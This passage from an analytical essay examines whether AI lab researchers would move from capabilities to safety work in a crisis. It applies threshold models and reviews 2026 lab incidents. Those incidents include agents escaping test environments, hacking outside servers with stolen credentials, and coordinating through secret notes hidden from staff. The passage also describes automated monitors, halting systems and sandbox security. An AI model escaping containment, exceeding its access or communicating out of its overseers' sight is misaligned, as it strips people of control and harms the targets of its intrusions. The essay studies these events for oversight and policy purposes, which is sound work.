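Chance alone could make similar labs respond differently. Suppose every lab draws 100 researchers at random from a large population in which each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. About 37% of labs would have nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody would ask. Another 14% or so would have one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so the requests would stop at one. In total, at most one researcher would ask in roughly half of the labs.

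The spread of opinion matters as well as the average. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25. About six people joined in when the standard deviation was just under 12.2, but nearly all did when it was slightly higher, because the wider spread included enough people willing to go early. A lab where everyone is moderately worried could therefore do less than one with a few alarmed people and a few who don't care.

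Friendships can change a person's decision. Suppose Ines will ask for a transfer once half of her colleagues have, and 48 out of 100 have done so. She would normally wait. But if she gives her friends' choices double weight, and 15 of her 20 friends have asked, she sees the proportion as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and asks too. Friendships can also stop a chain reaction. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result was a single rioter.

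Small differences among real staff probably matter less than this example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a little randomness to individual behaviour in the model makes the result less sensitive to small changes in the group. At Lab B, somebody with a threshold of 2 might have a bad week and ask for a transfer early, and the chain would continue.

The model also assumes that people can see what others have done. Transfer requests usually go privately to a manager, so 30 people at Lab A could have asked without the 31st knowing. A lab that wanted volunteers could publish a running total of requests.

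The lab could also let researchers make conditional offers to move. Each researcher would state, in confidence, how many others would have to move with her, and the lab would then transfer the largest group whose conditions were all met. At Lab B that group is all 100 researchers, because nobody there needs more than 99 others. Nobody risks being the only one to move, because a researcher whose condition isn't met stays where she is. Researchers would have to trust whoever keeps the list, so an outside organisation might be a better choice than their manager. The scheme would not recruit free riders, who prefer to stay no matter how many others move.

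### What delays acknowledgement or weakens its effect

Evidence of danger is often ambiguous. If a log seems to show a model hiding its actions, the cause may be deliberate deception or a fault in the logging software. Staff who agree that there is a problem can still disagree about its size. Some of Mills's sources thought researchers could find a way to control the most advanced models, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from near zero to 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), so a manager can usually find a respected expert who thinks the alarm is premature.

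Ambiguity also leaves room for motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like where it leads. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same case file on a road accident lawsuit and asked them to negotiate a settlement. When participants learned their side before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side seems to have changed how they read the file, even though they had only just been assigned that side.

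Capabilities researchers know which side they are on long before they open the logs, and they have far more at stake than those participants did. Some will also know much more about the evidence, which could make them harder to fool or better at finding excuses. A lab could reduce the problem by having reviewers from another team read the logs before learning whose model produced them.

People may also put more into a failing project because they chose it, which psychologists call escalating commitment. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), business students played an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part to fund first, and others inherited a predecessor's choice. They then learned how that choice had turned out and divided another $20 million. When it had gone badly, students who had made the choice themselves gave that part of the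 company about $13 million on average, while those who had inherited it gave less than $10 million.

Comparing the two groups isolates the effect of having made the original decision, although the students were spending imaginary money and it can be sensible to keep funding a struggling project. At a lab, the executive who approved a training method may be the least able to admit that it is dangerous, and staff will often wait for that executive to speak first. It would help to have someone who didn't approve the method decide whether to keep using it.

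Habituation works more slowly. The first time a model escapes its test environment, the lab may stop training for a week. By the tenth time, an engineer may file a report and continue working. Becoming calmer is reasonable if the earlier incidents showed that the safeguards worked, but not if the lab was lucky. Habituation also makes acknowledgement harder to start, because no single incident seems different enough from the last to justify a meeting.

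Finally, staff can accept the danger openly and treat it as a reason to beat their rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported fears among American labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would give the lead to China. Everyone then knows that the models are dangerous and that everyone else intends to keep building them. Ines's estimate of the chance that her colleagues will move could stay far below 60%, however frank the company meeting was. To raise her estimate, the lab would have to acknowledge the danger and say what it would stop doing.

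### How to tell acknowledgement from danger

Transfer requests may rise during a crisis because of the danger itself, even if public discussion adds nothing. The clearest test would compare staff who receive the same evidence in different ways. Suppose a lab sends a report privately to each of 100 researchers and presents it to another 100 in one meeting, with the same job offers and guarantees for both groups. If 8 people in the first group and 25 in the second ask for a transfer, shared knowledge probably explains most of the difference. A few of the extra requests would come from the meeting being more vivid than a document, which the lab could control for by having the first group watch a recording of the meeting alone.

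Few labs would run that experiment in an emergency, but the timing of requests can provide weaker evidence. A rise when the logs first circulate suggests that people are responding to the danger itself, while a rise weeks later, after an announcement that contained nothing new, suggests that they are responding to the shared acknowledgement. However, announcements usually come with new evidence, a frozen project or a better offer, any of which could move people on its own.

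Confidential surveys before and after an announcement would help separate these explanations. Acknowledgement is the more likely cause if researchers' own estimates of the danger hardly change but they think more of their colleagues are worried, and if the people who had most underestimated their colleagues' worry are the most likely to ask for a transfer. If researchers think more of their colleagues are worried but nobody asks for a transfer, the lab probably has a free-rider problem, which another meeting won't solve.

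## What researchers did during the 2026 safety incidents

In the summer and autumn of 2026, frontier lab staff saw strong evidence that their own companies' models could be dangerous, and many said publicly that they were worried. Their behaviour is a partial test of the five incentives, though it is better evidence of what researchers were willing to say than of what they were willing to work on.

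### July to November 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. ABC News reported that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had been cooperating for months by leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know about.

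The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so this was a separate concern.

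OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some RL training for two weeks and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Forlini called this the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety. Mowshowitz pointed out in his newsletter, thezvi, that labs had interrupted training before, for example when Anthropic rewound the training of its model Mythos because of an alignment mistake.

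A second pause began in September, after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. On 23 October the company said it had resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models, and barred internet access during training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

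The table lists what OpenAI stopped.

| Work that stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools on research clusters | Immediately after the break-in | Some work resumed under tighter controls |
| RL training on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Training resumed |
| Astra work that fell short of new security rules | From August | Each project could resume once it met the rules |
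| Largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI used smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment |
| Training and testing of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI fixed the security gap and resumed |

### Evidence that effort moved to safety

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have not published how many people they moved from capabilities work to safety work in these months. The available evidence comes from staff statements, computing figures and descriptions of new tasks, and nearly all of it concerns OpenAI.

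The most direct evidence comes from Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher at OpenAI. In August he told MTS, a live show and newsletter about AI, that his job and many other researchers' jobs were increasingly shifting towards aligning the models. MTS thought the Hugging Face incident had substantially changed the mood at OpenAI.

McLaughlin could have meant that managers were transferring people, or that researchers were staying on their teams but spending more of the week on alignment because the models kept misbehaving. If 300 researchers each moved a fifth of their time to safety, the lab would gain the equivalent of 60 full-time safety researchers without changing anyone's job title. A researcher who does this avoids most of the losses in the decision rule, since she keeps her team, her manager and her share of the credit for the next release. But this shift is easy to reverse and hard for outsiders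 to see. "Many" could also have meant 20 people or 500.

Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, according to an extract in thezvi. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also describes a shift of resources towards safety. Altman's remark gives no total. The company's figure of roughly 20% for monitoring is a share of the computing used to run the monitored models, so if those models accounted for half of a lab's research computing, monitoring them would add only 10% to the total.

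Computing is also a poor guide to how many people moved, because AI does most of the monitoring. Small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. People get involved when the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary and pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

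This arrangement gives research staff a safety duty without moving them to a safety team. A researcher whose experiment sets off the alarm has reason to hope it is false, so it helps that two other teams also receive the alert.

Securing the training environment took more human labour. OpenAI said this required substantial engineering and caused great cost and delays to frontier research. Staff had to review the suspended workloads one by one, decide which could safely resume and change the others. Infrastructure engineers probably did much of this work, and some of them would otherwise have been making training faster.

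OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the secure environments first, while a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused. If a researcher's capabilities experiment was still waiting, joining a safety project may have been the quickest way to run experiments again. That could have drawn people into safety work without an order or a bonus, though OpenAI hasn't said whether it did.

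A pause can also free up a lot of labour for a short time. Suppose 100 RL researchers can't do their usual training runs for two weeks, and all help secure the environment instead. Together they do 200 person-weeks of work, or about four years' worth for one person, and then return to their old jobs.

OpenAI also looked for help outside the company. MTS described an advertisement for researchers to work on the safety of self-improving AI, on projects including automated audits and ways to verify that labs were keeping to a slowdown agreement. In November OpenAI announced a security exercise in which researchers from another company, Cathedral, would join its own teams to look for weaknesses. These efforts suggest that existing staff couldn't meet the whole need, but a lab that had transferred none of its staff might also have sought outside help.

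There is less evidence about the other labs. Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But a lab can move people to safety work without slowing its training, so Anthropic's statement doesn't show what its researchers were doing.

### Capabilities work during and after the pauses

OpenAI continued other research, smaller training runs and product work during the August slowdown. Altman said the company still expected to ship "great new models soon" and that the slowdown would affect later releases. Experiments per researcher reached a record that month.

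Releases also continued. Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* the day after OpenAI announced Astra. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity agents, on 5 November and Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on 9 November (OpenAI's *Safety*). It also released GPT-6.2 Astra that month. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI placed the model in its "High" tier for AI self-improvement.

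These releases show that OpenAI still needed a great many people on capabilities and product work. Some researchers could have moved to safety anyway, since a model released in November may depend mostly on work finished months earlier. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that safety sometimes took priority, because a lab that delays a model it had planned to sell gives up revenue.

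Some of the new safety work will outlast the pauses. OpenAI now monitors everything its frontier research models do, and has teams of models try to escape from its test environments. Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues.

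Somebody has to write those documents and answer the alerts. If the lab enforces the requirement, an RL researcher who wants her run approved will have to do some safety work herself or find a colleague who can. Safety work would then contribute directly to a release, so researchers could more easily claim credit for it at a promotion review.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing on X that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies researching pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict text. This is capabilities work, so Coxon was the kind of researcher a lab might want to redeploy. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he left the industry instead.

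A job on a safety team would have done little to meet Coxon's objections. He thought the labs' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though, as Stanciuc explained, he didn't claim it was fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide by themselves to develop such powerful AI. To keep someone with these views, a lab would have to change its plans, because guaranteeing the same share grants in a new job wouldn't be enough.

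Coxon gave up all of his Anthropic equity. He had been there for four months, and employees' shares don't start to vest until six. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

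Jacob Coxon's announcement that he was quitting Anthropic drew more than 115 million views in about a day. A flood of messages followed inside the company, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

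Other colleagues called the posts "broadly accurate". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan under which the company would keep building.

This came very close to the common knowledge that can help researchers coordinate, because Anthropic's staff could now be fairly sure that their colleagues had read the warning and that senior people accepted much of it. But staff could accept the danger without agreeing on what to do about it. Coxon thought the risk was a reason to leave. Someone who shared Hubinger's estimate could just as easily conclude that Anthropic needed more safety researchers, or that it had to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

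### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute.

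OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken the trust their work required. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but gave no details. It didn't connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a later statement quoted by ABC News, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

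The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied giving The Information material for an article about how hard Astra might be to monitor, and denied acting improperly in their dealings with METR. They also said the abrupt dismissals, and what people were saying about them, had made current employees afraid to speak up.

The three described different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He said communicating with METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never completed her request to remove it. Balesni, who had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's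 near-term interests. Their letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has given no specific evidence, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. The reasons may differ from person to person, and Wang's has no apparent connection with METR.

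The case does show a risk in some safety jobs. A researcher investigating an accident may have to discuss confidential systems with an outside auditor every week, and can get into trouble if the company later decides that she said too much. Ines can design coding tasks for years without talking to an auditor. A lab could reduce the risk to investigators by writing down what each one may share and having someone other than the investigator's manager settle disputes about it. This would also protect the company from employees who do mishandle secrets.

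### Staff influence on company policy

Researchers had more visible success in changing their companies' political positions. Employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. Researchers also made it harder for Anthropic to reach a deal with the Pentagon after a dispute with senior officials earlier in the year.

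It is unclear how much staff contributed to the change. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but said the pace of the company's technological progress ultimately drove its positions. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash, and that they now saw some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape it in their favour. The employees who took credit for the change and the source who blamed them for it may both have had reasons to exaggerate the employees' influence.

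Staff also seem to have had an ally in Pachocki, the chief scientist. He said he signed "Pacing the Frontier" because labs and countries urgently needed tools to coordinate. OpenAI later said it would work with other labs on common standards and argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop.

These concessions are much easier to make than redeploying researchers. Backing an audit bill doesn't take anyone off work on the next model, and dropping a $25 million donation saves the donor money. So staff influence on policy doesn't show that the same people could have persuaded OpenAI to move 200 researchers to safety work, or that they tried.

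### What the incidents suggest about the five incentives

Coxon's resignation shows that unvested equity doesn't stop everyone from leaving. But he is one person, who had worked at Anthropic for four months and held shares in another lab. A colleague who had worked at Anthropic for years might have had far more to lose. His remark about valuation fits the evidence that equity can discourage employees from speaking out. Hubinger's reply is evidence against a strong version of that claim, because he was still employed by a company about to list its shares when he replied.

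Other researchers may have been waiting for their equity before they left. OpenAI's employee share sale in August and Anthropic's listing in November gave people reasons to stay that were unrelated to their work. Anthropic could check its records to see whether worried new hires were more likely to resign in their seventh month, just after their first shares vested, than in their fifth.

The standing of safety work at OpenAI probably rose in some ways and fell in others. The chief scientist signed a letter about slowing down, the chief executive talked about misalignment, and safety projects got priority for secure computing. These were signs to researchers that the work mattered. But the company was also reorganising its safety teams, and it then dismissed people who had investigated the most important accident in its history.

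Public attention went mostly to Coxon, who had left. Paddo counted 169 million views for Coxon's posts by 13 September, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI. A researcher who quietly moved from coding tasks to monitoring that month would not have drawn that much attention.

The incidents gave researchers real failures to study, such as agents that spent months leaving one another secret notes, and these were more interesting than hypothetical ones. McLaughlin's statement is consistent with researchers following their curiosity, but they may also have moved to this work because their managers asked or because their usual training runs had stopped. Much of the work was also inside the RL pipeline they already knew, which probably helped.

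Anthropic researchers seem to have gone on believing through the crisis that capabilities work does good. Coxon said that researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He told Mills that the fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and could help people justify pressing ahead.

OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic saw no need to, much like the situation in which Ines took a job at a rival. If offers from rivals are as powerful as her example suggests, OpenAI should have lost some capabilities researchers to Anthropic. But two weeks was too short to test this, because most people need longer than that to find a new job, negotiate the pay and resign, and by then the researchers' training runs were working again. A six-month pause would be a much better test.

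The publicly known departures are also weak evidence about whether reassigned staff quit. Coxon resigned because he thought the labs were being too reckless. A researcher who left because she found alignment work dull would have had no reason to say so publicly, and might have told her manager only that she had a better offer. Public resignations will therefore make it look as if labs lose people mainly by doing too little about safety, even if just as many leave because they dislike being reassigned.

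OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team during a safety crisis, including two who knew the Hugging Face case well. Whatever the company's reasons, fear of losing scarce staff didn't stop its managers. They might be more cautious about losing the researchers who train its models.

### Other explanations

Several things besides the five incentives could explain what researchers and labs did. One is that the crisis was only partial. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, but the incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, and most projects stopped for weeks at most. Staff at several labs openly accepted that the danger was real, while the labs disagreed about whether to slow down. By the definitions used here, the crisis was visible and partly acknowledged. It may be weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis in which every lab froze the same projects.

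Politicians were also pressing the companies. On 10 August Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against labs that didn't slow down, and TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* raised the question of how much this had influenced OpenAI. The threat can't have prompted OpenAI's two-week pause, which was over by 18 August and so must have begun by 4 August, at least six days before the threat. It could still have influenced the decision to announce the pause or to keep the largest run on hold. The companies made later decisions under heavier pressure, and in November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments.

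OpenAI had also committed itself in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge dangerous abilities, required it to pause development of a model that reached the critical level for hacking. Forlini noted this when explaining the restrictions on Astra. Some of the slowdown may therefore have followed from a rule that managers wrote before the crisis, regardless of whether staff felt differently about their work. This is mildly encouraging for labs that want to set redeployment rules before a crisis.

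The slowdown was also in OpenAI's own interest. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, Joshua Saxe described OpenAI as a rational business protecting itself, since nobody wants to train models that keep hacking their containers and exposing the company to lawsuits. Mowshowitz largely agreed but thought OpenAI deserved some credit for making a real sacrifice. If Saxe is right, labs may be fairly willing to shift effort to safety when misbehaviour makes a model harder to use. They would have much less reason to do so if a model worked perfectly for customers but was dangerous to everyone else.

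There is no good comparison group for OpenAI. The ideal would be a similar lab that had no incidents, but TechSpot reported that agents from Anthropic and Meta had gone rogue as well. The labs also differed in their equity plans, management and staff. If OpenAI moved more staff to safety than Anthropic did, it might be because OpenAI's problems were worse or because Anthropic already had more safety researchers.

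Finally, most career decisions, unlike signatures, are private. Even if every signatory of "Pacing the Frontier" were among the 20,900 researchers and engineers whom Zeki tracks, they would make up only about 5% of that group. Some of the other 95% may have been just as worried but afraid to sign. The letter asked governments to help slow everyone down, so a researcher could sign it sincerely and still intend to stay on capabilities work until that happened.

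The labs could answer many of these questions from their own records. For each month of 2026, a lab could publish how many capabilities researchers it asked to do safety work, how many agreed, how many refused and how many of each group later resigned. It could also count people who kept their job title but spent at least half their time on safety, since McLaughlin's remark suggests that much of the change may have occurred among them.
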